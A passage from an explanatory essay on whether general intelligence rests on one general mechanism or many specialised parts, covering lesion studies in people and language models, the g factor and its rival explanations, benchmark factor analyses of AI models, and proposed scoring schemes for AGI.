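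Cosmides and Tooby think general mechanisms are weak because "jacks of all trades are masters of none". They also argue that a mind with only general mechanisms could never get started, because at any moment it could do an unlimited number of things and would have no way to know which problems matter or when it had solved one.

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, think that motivation is enough for a general mechanism to start working. A hungry child has a problem and can tell when she has solved it, but her hunger doesn't determine how she solves it. She can cry for a parent, repeat what worked yesterday, copy someone else or make a plan. Chiappe and MacDonald still accept that people could not have evolved as pure general-purpose problem solvers, and that modules suit stable problems, such as perceiving three-dimensional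 space.

Their main argument is that people and animals solve problems their ancestors never faced, and a module would have no ready-made response to such problems. They think humans often faced such problems while evolving. European pollen records show forest and cold, dry steppe replacing each other repeatedly over the past million years, and some swings between glacial and warm conditions took only decades.

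The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. Some ravens got it by pulling up a length of string, holding it down with a foot and pulling again. Each movement may be innate, but the sequence was new. Heinrich concluded that the birds had worked out the solution in advance, because they solved the problem suddenly, without trial and error. A sceptic could answer that each pull brings the meat visibly closer, so a raven might not need to plan beyond the next pull.

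Natural selection can favour a mechanism for dealing with new problems. This is compatible with Cosmides and Tooby's claim that evolution can only adapt animals to conditions that recur, because animals repeatedly meet new problems even though no particular one recurs. Evidence that flexible behaviour was useful doesn't settle whether a flexible animal has one general mechanism or a large set of specialised ones that it can combine in new ways.

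Yudkowsky agrees with Cosmides and Tooby in expecting a mind to have many different parts, but he thinks most of them serve internal functions, as the heart does in the body, rather than solving external problems such as spotting cheats. A part with a specialised function can therefore be useful in many domains. Even a part that seems tied to one external problem may have wider uses. He cites evidence from brain damage that the face-recognition system also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise.

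### Brain damage and reasoning

Studies of brain damage can test which parts people need for which abilities. The *multiple-demand network* is a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become active during many kinds of difficult task. Some of these regions lie beside parts of the *language network*, which responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words, and the exact positions differ from person to person. So if damage to the frontal lobe impairs someone's reasoning, damage to either network could be responsible.

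Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, tried to separate the roles of the multiple-demand and language networks in 80 patients with brain injuries. They mapped the networks using brain scans of healthy people, 63 for the multiple-demand network and 220 for the language network, and estimated how much of each network every patient had lost. They then used puzzles involving shapes and letters to measure the patients' *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems when learned knowledge is of little help. They estimated how much of this ability each patient had lost by comparing the patient's score with the score expected from their age and estimated IQ before the injury.

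They also tested verbal fluency by giving patients a minute to list words beginning with a particular letter, then removed the part of the score that fluid intelligence could predict. The table gives the correlations between damage and performance. A negative number means that patients with more damage did worse.

| Network with damage | Change in fluid intelligence | Verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
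| Multiple-demand | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Language | 0.04 | −0.28 |

Only the two negative correlations were statistically significant. More damage to the multiple-demand network was associated with poorer reasoning, and more damage to the language network was associated with poorer fluency. This pattern, called a *double dissociation*, makes it unlikely that the results merely reflect the total amount of damage.

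The effect was modest, though, since a correlation of −0.30 means damage to the multiple-demand network accounted for about 9% of the variation in how much fluid intelligence the patients had lost. Woolgar and colleagues also excluded people with obvious aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, and studying those people is the best way to test whether reasoning needs language.

In 2005 Rosemary Varley and her colleagues reported on three patients with severe grammatical impairments who could still add, subtract, multiply and divide, including in problems with brackets. More recent work with aphasic patients by Hope Kean and colleagues, cited in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), suggests that logical reasoning doesn't depend on natural language either. These patients were adults who lost language after learning to reason, so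 language may still help children develop some of these abilities.

The role of the multiple-demand network is more controversial. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people on twelve puzzles in which they had to choose the missing piece of a pattern. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average, patients with damage to the right frontal lobe 6.5, and patients with damage to the left frontal lobe 7.7. Patients with damage elsewhere solved 8.1, which did not differ significantly from the healthy average. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a patient's score.

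The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured the extent of the damage differently. Woolgar and colleagues estimated the volume of the network that each patient had lost. Cipolotti and colleagues calculated the percentage of each patient's damage that lay inside the network. On their measure, a patient with 2 cm³ of damage, all inside the network, is rated at 100%, while a patient with 40 cm³ of damage, 10 cm³ of it inside, is rated at only 25% despite losing five times as much of the network. They also compared patients with and without damage to the network, but the groups were very unequal in size, with 153 patients in one and 23 in the other. In a more detailed analysis, damage to one part of the network in the right frontal lobe did predict lower scores.

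The choice of test also affects which abilities a patient seems to have lost. *Binet's Error* recounts that frontal damage often leaves IQ scores unaffected, which is puzzling if the frontal lobes are important for intelligence. John Duncan, one of Woolgar's co-authors, explains this by pointing out that IQ tests partly measure acquired knowledge. He designed another test in which people have to follow a few simple instructions, such as reading out only the letters on the right. Patients with frontal damage often fail to follow the instructions even though they understand and remember them.

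Reasoning may also rely on several networks. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence, again from Kean and colleagues, that a brain network separate from both the language and multiple-demand networks is specialised for abstract formal reasoning.

### Disabling parts of language models

Researchers can switch off chosen units in a language model and then restore them, which they can't do with neurons in a person. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used neuroscientists' method for finding the brain's language network. They gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words and identified the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. In ten of the models, they then disabled the most selective units by setting their outputs to zero.

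One version of Meta's Llama normally continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and still did so after the researchers disabled a random 1% of its units. When they instead disabled the 1% most selective for language, it wrote "of An O of An O of". Across the ten models, disabling just 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on language tests. In a model with 131,072 units, that is about 164.

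They looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. The results were much less consistent. Using one test for each ability, they found evidence of specialised reasoning units in three of ten models and specialised social units in four.

They also couldn't show that a model's reasoning survives the loss of its language units, because the models received every task as text and couldn't answer questions they couldn't understand. A person with aphasia, by contrast, can still attempt a puzzle made of shapes.

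*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects to disabling units by setting their outputs to zero. Suppose a unit outputs about 50 whatever the text is. It carries no information about the text, but the rest of the network has adjusted to that value during training. Setting it to zero gives later units an input unlike any they had in training, and the whole model may fail. Disabling a random set of units is not a complete check against this, because the set may contain few such units. The "language network" might therefore consist partly of units with unusually large outputs.

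*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence of specialisation, using 46 tasks and six models. The researchers estimated which neurons mattered for each task, then disabled them to check. Disabling neurons that mattered for language tasks lowered scores on other language tasks by 20.4%, and scores on other kinds of task by less than 0.5%. The models made grammatical errors but mostly kept their ability to reason. When the researchers disabled neurons for physical reasoning, the models wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. Scores on other physical tasks fell by 16%, about four times as much as scores on other kinds of task.

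Nobody designed these groups of neurons, so they support the suggestion that a simple training rule can produce a complex organisation.

But the separation is far from complete. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that across 20 models, disabling units for *theory of mind* (the ability to work out what others believe or want) generally also made the models worse at understanding what people mean beyond their literal words. For example, "It's cold in here" may be a request to close the window. We would expect this overlap if each subsystem serves several abilities.

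Some parts specialise in internal functions, like those Yudkowsky had in mind. In most language models, attention layers move information between words, while feed-forward layers process each word's information separately. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that models with damaged feed-forward layers tended to write vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt, while damage to the attention layers caused a different pattern of errors. Neither kind of layer is dedicated to a subject such as chess or French, and both contribute to almost everything a model writes.

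### What a loss of function can show

A double dissociation is better evidence of separate parts than a single one. Suppose two tasks draw on the same mental resource, and one needs 3 units and the other 6. An injury that leaves a patient with 4 units will stop her doing the harder task but not the easier one. No injury to that resource could have the opposite effect. If another patient fails only the easier task, the two tasks must depend on at least partly different resources.

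Even if two domains show a double dissociation, the mind may not have a separate part for each. In the three-domain example, losing imagery harms plumbing more than chess, and losing memory harms chess more than plumbing, but the mind has no part dedicated to either domain.

A loss also doesn't show how much of an ability a part produces. In the multiplication example, setting either memory or imagery to 0 reduces planning ability from 4 to 0, so each part appears to be responsible for all of it.

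Sometimes a deficit appears only when several parts fail together. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for groups of attention heads (the components of an attention layer) whose removal causes aphasia-like errors. In 37 of the 54 groups, restoring any single head was enough to undo the target pattern. The search partly guaranteed this result by dropping heads that weren't needed. Even so, the models remained impaired. Their median score was 4 out of 15 test items with the whole group disabled, 5.5 with the most helpful single head restored, and 8.5 when intact.

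A part of a mind may contribute to an ability even if removing it causes no visible loss. If a person can find her way equally well by picturing a map or by remembering a list of turns, she can lose the method she normally uses and still navigate as well as before. A test can also miss a real loss. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models kept their scores on a widely used test of knowledge after researchers removed 40% of their layers, although they became steadily worse at predicting text.

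To find out whether a set of parts can produce an ability by itself, researchers have to check whether the ability survives without the other parts. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* recommends looking for sets of components that are necessary and sufficient for a task, with nothing superfluous. In a language model, researchers can approximate this test by replacing all the other components' activity with uninformative values. They can't do this in a living brain, so lesion studies can identify regions that people need for reasoning but can't show that those regions are sufficient for it.

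## Do correlated test scores reveal a general mechanism?

Besides studying brain damage, psychologists have looked for the sources of mental ability by comparing people's scores on different tests. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Their marks in French and English, for example, correlated at 0.67. Later researchers found the same pattern, which they call the *positive manifold*, in many other tests and populations. People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at shape puzzles, although the two tasks seem to have little in common. An obvious explanation is that both tasks draw on a single general mechanism.

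### How to extract a general factor

Here is an invented example, in which a psychologist has given four tests to a large group of people and calculated the correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Number series | Shape puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number series** | 0.72 | | |
| **Shape puzzles** | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| **Repeating digits** | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

*Factor analysis* models a table of correlations between tests using a few hidden quantities, called factors. In the simplest version, every test measures the same general factor plus something specific to that test. A test's *loading* is its correlation with the general factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

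The psychologist can work backwards from the table to the loadings. She multiplies vocabulary's correlation with number series by its correlation with shape puzzles, then divides by the correlation between those other two tests: 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. The other loadings cancel out, so 0.81 is the square of vocabulary's loading, which must be 0.9. She then divides vocabulary's correlation with each other test by 0.9, which gives loadings of 0.8 for number series, 0.7 for shape puzzles and 0.6 for repeating digits. She has not used the last two correlations in the bottom row, and the loadings predict both correctly, since 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

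The general factor, or *g*, accounts for 81% of the variation in vocabulary scores (0.9 squared) and about 58% of the variation across all four tests. Real tables never fit this neatly. Psychologists usually find narrower factors as well, which the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model places below *g* in a hierarchy.

Many researchers use a related method, *principal component analysis*. Its first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores. If all the correlations are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight. So the general factor is a summary of the positive correlations and adds no independent evidence of a common cause. With five tests, the first component's share can't be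 lower than 20%, which is what completely unrelated tests would give. Five tests that all correlate at 0.5 would give 60%.

A summary can be useful without being a cause. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare thermometers with an economic index. If several thermometers rise and fall together, it is because temperature causes their readings. An economic index also summarises many figures that move together, but it doesn't cause any company's success. Psychologists know that g helps to predict how people will do at school and at work, but this would be true whether g were a cause or only a summary.

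### Four ways to produce the same correlations

Spearman suggested that g is a kind of mental energy that people have in different amounts and use in every intellectual task. Later candidates include the speed of information processing and the efficiency of the brain. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a century of research has not produced agreement on what g is or how it affects test scores.

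*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements. People vary equally in each one, being good at one element says nothing about being good at another, and a test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. Two tests that each use a random 500 elements will have about 250 in common. Their correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

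$$r = \frac{250}{\sqrt{500 \times 500}} = 0.5$$

Tests built this way correlate with each other at about 0.5, however many there are. With twenty tests, the chance that a given element is in all of them is about one in a million, so there is almost certainly no element that every test uses. Even so, the first component of any five of these tests would account for about 60% of the variation, which is at the top of the usual range for human test scores.

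Thomson's model can also reproduce the table above. Suppose the vocabulary test uses 81% of the elements, number series 64%, shape puzzles 49% and repeating digits 36%. Out of 1,000 elements, vocabulary and number series then share about 518, so their correlation is 518 / √(810 × 640) = 0.72. The other five correlations also match the table, apart from small sampling errors.

Critics such as Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests load highly on g, although a test that samples few elements should have a low loading. They also cited the very specific effects of some brain damage. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure how robust the findings behind these objections are. Tredoux (2025) complains that Thomson's model only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and notes that Thomson himself denied that it accurately described how the mind works.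 A person's total over all the elements in the model does behave much like g. But the two models have different implications for the brain, because a single injury might destroy Spearman's energy, while no small injury could remove a thousand scattered elements.

Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a third explanation, *mutualism*, in 2006. They suggest that abilities help one another to grow during childhood. For example, a child who knows more words can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. Each ability has its own limit, K, which depends on genes and environment, and also gets help from the others. In their equations, growth stops when

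$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

where x is the final level of an ability and M is how much another ability helps it.

Suppose vocabulary and reasoning each add a fifth of their own level to the other. A child whose limits are both 10 ends up with 12.5 in each. Another child with a vocabulary limit of 20 and the same reasoning limit ends up with about 22.9 in vocabulary and 14.6 in reasoning, so her higher vocabulary limit has also improved her reasoning. In a population where the two limits are unrelated but vary equally, the final abilities would correlate at about 0.38.

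The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that the general factor is stable from the age of three, whereas mutualism should make correlations grow throughout childhood. Van der Maas and Kan reply that his main premise is mistaken. Some direct evidence also supports mutualism. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* cites findings that children's vocabulary and their reasoning about visual patterns each benefit from growth in the other.

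The most recent of the four explanations is *process overlap theory*, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016. As *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains, it resembles Thomson's model in that no single process is necessary for every item on every test. But many different tests use the same *executive processes*, such as updating what one holds in mind or ignoring distractions, so the overlap is not random.

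These processes also act as bottlenecks. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* describes how one verbal skill can make up for another, but not for a failure in one of these processes. A person who doesn't know a word may be able to guess its meaning from its Latin root. But if she loses track of the question, her knowledge of Latin won't help, and the same lapse would ruin her answer to a shape puzzle.

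Van der Maas and colleagues think several of these explanations are probably true at once. Tests that use only one ability are hard to design, so some overlap is inevitable, and it would be surprising if abilities never helped one another grow. Working memory may also be central to the network and therefore correlate very highly with g.

### What the general factor leaves open

More correlations between test scores would not settle whether a general mechanism produces them. *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that Thomson's model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different brains. Similarly, Van der Maas and colleagues prove that if every ability helps every other equally, the mutualism model implies exactly the same pattern of variation as a single factor with equal loadings.

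So the general factor only weakly constrains a mind's architecture. It is evidence against an architecture in which abilities use separate parts, develop separately and respond to separate influences. But it could arise in a mind with one learning procedure or in one with hundreds of specialised parts.

Researchers have to intervene to distinguish the explanations. If Spearman was right, practising vocabulary should improve vocabulary scores and leave g unchanged. If Thomson was right, it should also improve scores on other tests to the extent that they use the same elements. Under mutualism, a child who learns more words should later reason better than she otherwise would. Improvement in one domain from training in another, called *transfer*, is often weak and mostly limited to related abilities. These findings don't rule out mutualism, because in simulations, weak and sparse interactions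 are enough to make all the correlations positive.

*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests that test scores alone might distinguish the models if we use more than their correlations. If people take ten tests and only one factor matters, plotting each person's expected scores as a point in ten dimensions should put every point on one line. Thomson's model doesn't seem to impose this constraint, but the suggestion is tentative, and random errors would scatter real scores around the line even if only one factor mattered.

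### General factors in AI models

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. An early example, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and Conway, 2023), found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. (Conway co-authored process overlap theory.) *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so a general factor above the three is possible, as in the human hierarchy.

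In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, the critic of mutualism, found a general factor in a much larger sample. They recommended treating it as achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of the ability to solve new problems. The same year, Ruan and colleagues analysed 77 models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They interpreted the first component as general capability, with smaller components for reasoning and programming.

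*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) again found a single factor across ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute found an even larger first component, though in only 19 models.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 66% of the variance |
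| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | General factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because they depend on which models and tests the researchers included. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, used a broader and more recent set of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and found that the first component accounted for only about half the variance. It had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

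Epoch also found a second component of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored highly on it were good at long tasks such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the bottom five all came from OpenAI.

The strong agreement between benchmarks led Epoch to create its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

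$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. For example, the first ARC-AGI test has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so the formula predicts about 25% for a model with a capability of 140 and 72% for one with 150. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skills, is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08, so the same two models should score 39% and 59%.

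The index lets us compare models that have taken different tests. But the formula assumes that one number per model is enough, so the existence of the index is not evidence for a general capability. The relevant evidence is how well the formula predicts actual scores, and Epoch reports a very good match with some consistent exceptions. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models do better at software engineering than their general index predicts and worse at mathematics, though the mathematics gap was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

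### Bigger budgets and newer models

Models may also be good at many things at once for reasons unrelated to how they work inside. Expensive houses tend to have better roofs, kitchens and wiring than cheap ones because wealthy buyers pay for all three. A general factor of house quality would reflect buyers' budgets rather than a mechanism in the house that makes both roofs and kitchens good.

AI developers' budgets have grown quickly, so much of the variation between models is between old and new ones. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 20 on the first test and 30 on the second, while another from that year scores 30 and 20. One model from 2025 scores 80 on the first test and 90 on the second, while another scores 90 and 80. Within each year, the model that is better at one test is worse at the other, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, the correlation is 0.95.

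Epoch AI says this affects its own figures. The median correlation between benchmarks in its data is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and falls only to 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But some benchmarks cover models released many years apart, whose scores would differ on almost any task.

Krakauer tried to correct for release date by removing the general trend over time, which accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on each of his five benchmarks. The first component's share then fell from 90% to 77%, so newer models' advantage explains some of the factor but not most of it. This correction does not remove every difference in scale, because a developer may release a small model and a large one on the same day, and the large one will usually be better at nearly everything. In Burnell and colleagues' data, comprehension correlated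 at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights in the model.

Shared training data may also cause test scores to correlate. Most developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which include material on law, chemistry and programming. A developer who collects more text, or filters it better, can raise a model's scores in all three subjects even if the model doesn't apply what it learned in one subject to another.

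Correlated scores may also reflect developers' aims. Epoch distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, from a "contingent" one, in which the abilities are unrelated but developers work on all of them because customers want them. It regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on multi-step coding tasks didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if improvement in one domain spread readily to the rest.

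Epoch acknowledges that neither observation is conclusive, because training on specialised data might still transfer well to other tasks. It suggests testing models on an unusual task they weren't trained on and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. In his comparison of four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance was 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. The last group contains only four models, which can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component's share would be at least a third even if their scores were random. Saturation could also explain the decline, because when most new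 models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and contain more noise.

He also finds that removing the general factor makes seven of the ten correlations between five benchmarks negative, and that the ten average −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but most of the negative correlation follows from arithmetic. His first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it subtracts each model's overall level, and a model that is above its own level on one benchmark has to be below it on others. If the five remainders have equal variance and sum to zero, their average correlation is −0.25, whatever the models are like. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science, for example, still correlate at 0.59, which suggests that both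 depend on something that the other benchmarks depend on less.

### What all members of a population share

Even a perfect analysis of differences between people would miss whatever they all have to the same degree, like the mental imagery in the previous section's planning example. All healthy pigeons have wings, so wings account for none of the variation in how fast the birds fly. If some pigeons have a parasite, then speed, endurance and agility will all correlate, because the sick birds do badly at everything. A researcher could extract a general factor of flying ability from these data, but it would measure the effect of the parasite.

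The same is true of minds. A smith and a ship's captain do very different work, but both constantly correct their movements with the help of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. If everyone's cerebellum worked equally well, this shared mechanism would produce no correlation between the two skills. Van der Maas and colleagues similarly point out that the amount of training explains much of why some people play chess better than others, but not how anyone chooses a move.

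A general factor is neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence. Krakauer cites evidence of one in mice, which cannot learn skills such as plumbing. Conversely, a thousand identical copies of a generally intelligent system, differing only in random errors, would show no general factor. The language models in these studies are mostly variations on the transformer, so the factor cannot show how much of their breadth comes from that design.

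The correlations are still informative. If abilities depended on completely separate mechanisms, something else, such as health or schooling, would have to explain why they correlate. The parasite's broad effect also suggests that speed, endurance and agility all depend on something it damages, perhaps the muscles.

How strongly the correlations support common mechanisms depends on how likely they would be without them. Health and schooling affect many abilities at once, so test scores could correlate even if abilities shared no important mechanisms. Suppose someone puts the chance of positive correlations at 95% if abilities share important mechanisms and 60% if they don't. If she started out 50% confident in shared mechanisms, the correlations should raise her confidence only to about 61%.

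The comparison between people and chimpanzees is stronger evidence because it can reveal mechanisms that nearly all people share. People outperform chimpanzees in so many domains that it would be a strange coincidence if each advantage had a separate source, though several improvements, rather than one, might still explain them all.

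## Can a list of cognitive abilities serve as the definition?

Psychologists disagree about what causes the general factor, but they largely agree on how to classify the abilities beneath it. Some AI researchers now use such a classification to define general intelligence as doing as well as a person in every ability listed. Like the optimisation account, this approach judges a system by its results and doesn't specify the mechanism. But the results are scores for abilities such as memory, reasoning and hearing, so the classification also looks rather like a list of the mind's parts.

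### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The best-known classification of cognitive abilities is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use on new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills they have already acquired. His student Horn added further abilities, including several kinds of memory and perception. In 1993 Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test scores. He arranged abilities in three layers, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Associative memory, which people use to link a new name to a face, is a narrow ability that belongs to the broad ability of long-term memory.

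Horn rejected the general factor and Carroll kept it, so researchers can use the list of broad abilities without deciding whether a general factor exists. Almost all major IQ tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow the model.

Because the model comes mostly from factor analysis, it may miss abilities that nearly everyone has to the same degree.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

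*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model into a scoring scheme for AI. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It uses people as the reference point because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. The paper's 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a leading developer of the model, and Gary Marcus, a critic of claims that AGI has arrived.

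The scheme has ten parts worth ten points each, and only a system with all 100 points counts as an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues call the parts "domains", though most are abilities that people use in many fields.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
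| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
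| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. The tasks are examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact questions, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

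The most striking result is that both models scored zero for storing new memories. They had to learn the user's circumstances afresh in each conversation, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a form of amnesia. Henry Molaison had a similar condition: after his operation he kept his old knowledge but could add almost nothing to it.

If general intelligence is the capacity to learn unfamiliar domains, this zero is much more serious than losing ten points suggests. A learner driver who forgot every lesson would never learn to drive, however well she did on the other nine parts. The weights within the parts are also odd, since planning is worth one point in the whole scheme, the same as drawing circles with a mouse.

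These scores are also out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of AGI forecasts, gives the same two totals. Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. Such a model would probably score higher than GPT-5 on reasoning at least, because that part covers the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI tests, on which newer models do far better.

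A new score would have been useful in September 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. A published list of tasks at least lets other people check such a claim.

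### Two ways to average a profile

A system could total 57% by being mediocre at everything, or by being excellent at some things and hopeless at others. If there were only two abilities, each scored between 0 and 1, the arithmetic mean would be half the sum of the scores, and the geometric mean would be the square root of their product.

| System | Reasoning | Memory | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
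|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uneven | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| One-sided | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which lets brilliance in one ability make up for complete failure in another. He proposes a family of averages that contains both means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

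Here s is the score for each of the n abilities, and p controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, M is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weak abilities even more heavily. The uneven system's harmonic mean is 0.18. Fourati's final measure is the average of M over p from −1 to 1. It is about 0.32 for the uneven system but stays at 0.5 for the even one.

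He applied this to the published scores of the two models, using the first version's 58% for GPT-5:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, since one of its ten scores is zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing every zero with one in a million, and his results depend heavily on that number. If he had used one in a hundred, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39% and its score on his measure about 36%. We can't determine from the data which replacement is better, because Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points and describe storage as "near 0%", so their zero could stand for either value.

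Fourati also supports his measure by comparing it with other tests. GPT-5 Pro scored 18% on the second ARC-AGI test, which is closer to the 24% his measure gives GPT-5 than to 58%. But a percentage on that test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles, so there is no reason to expect it to match his measure.

His better argument is that abilities depend on one another. Someone following a lecture needs hearing, working memory and background knowledge all at once, and excellent hearing won't help if she forgets each sentence before the next. That favours something like the geometric mean. But answering a letter doesn't require hearing, so deafness should not lower a person's score on that task. The right average therefore depends on which tasks people want a system to do, and how often those tasks need several abilities together.

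Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest component limits its power, and warn that a system with 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would be badly impaired. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores with the total. With Fourati's floor of one in a million, the system in their example could have a geometric mean of only 25%. But the choice of mean affects only claims about how close an incomplete system is to AGI, not which systems they would call an AGI, since a system that scores 100% in every ability scores 100% on every mean.

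### DeepMind's profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes ten *faculties* and avoids the problem by not calculating a total. Burnell earlier led the factor analysis that found three factors in language models, and Shane Legg is a co-author of the new paper.

Eight of the faculties are basic:

- *Perception*: taking in information from the environment.
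- *Generation*: producing speech, text, movements and other outputs.
- *Attention*: focusing on what matters.
- *Learning*: acquiring knowledge and skills.
- *Memory*: keeping and retrieving information over time.
- *Reasoning*: drawing valid conclusions.
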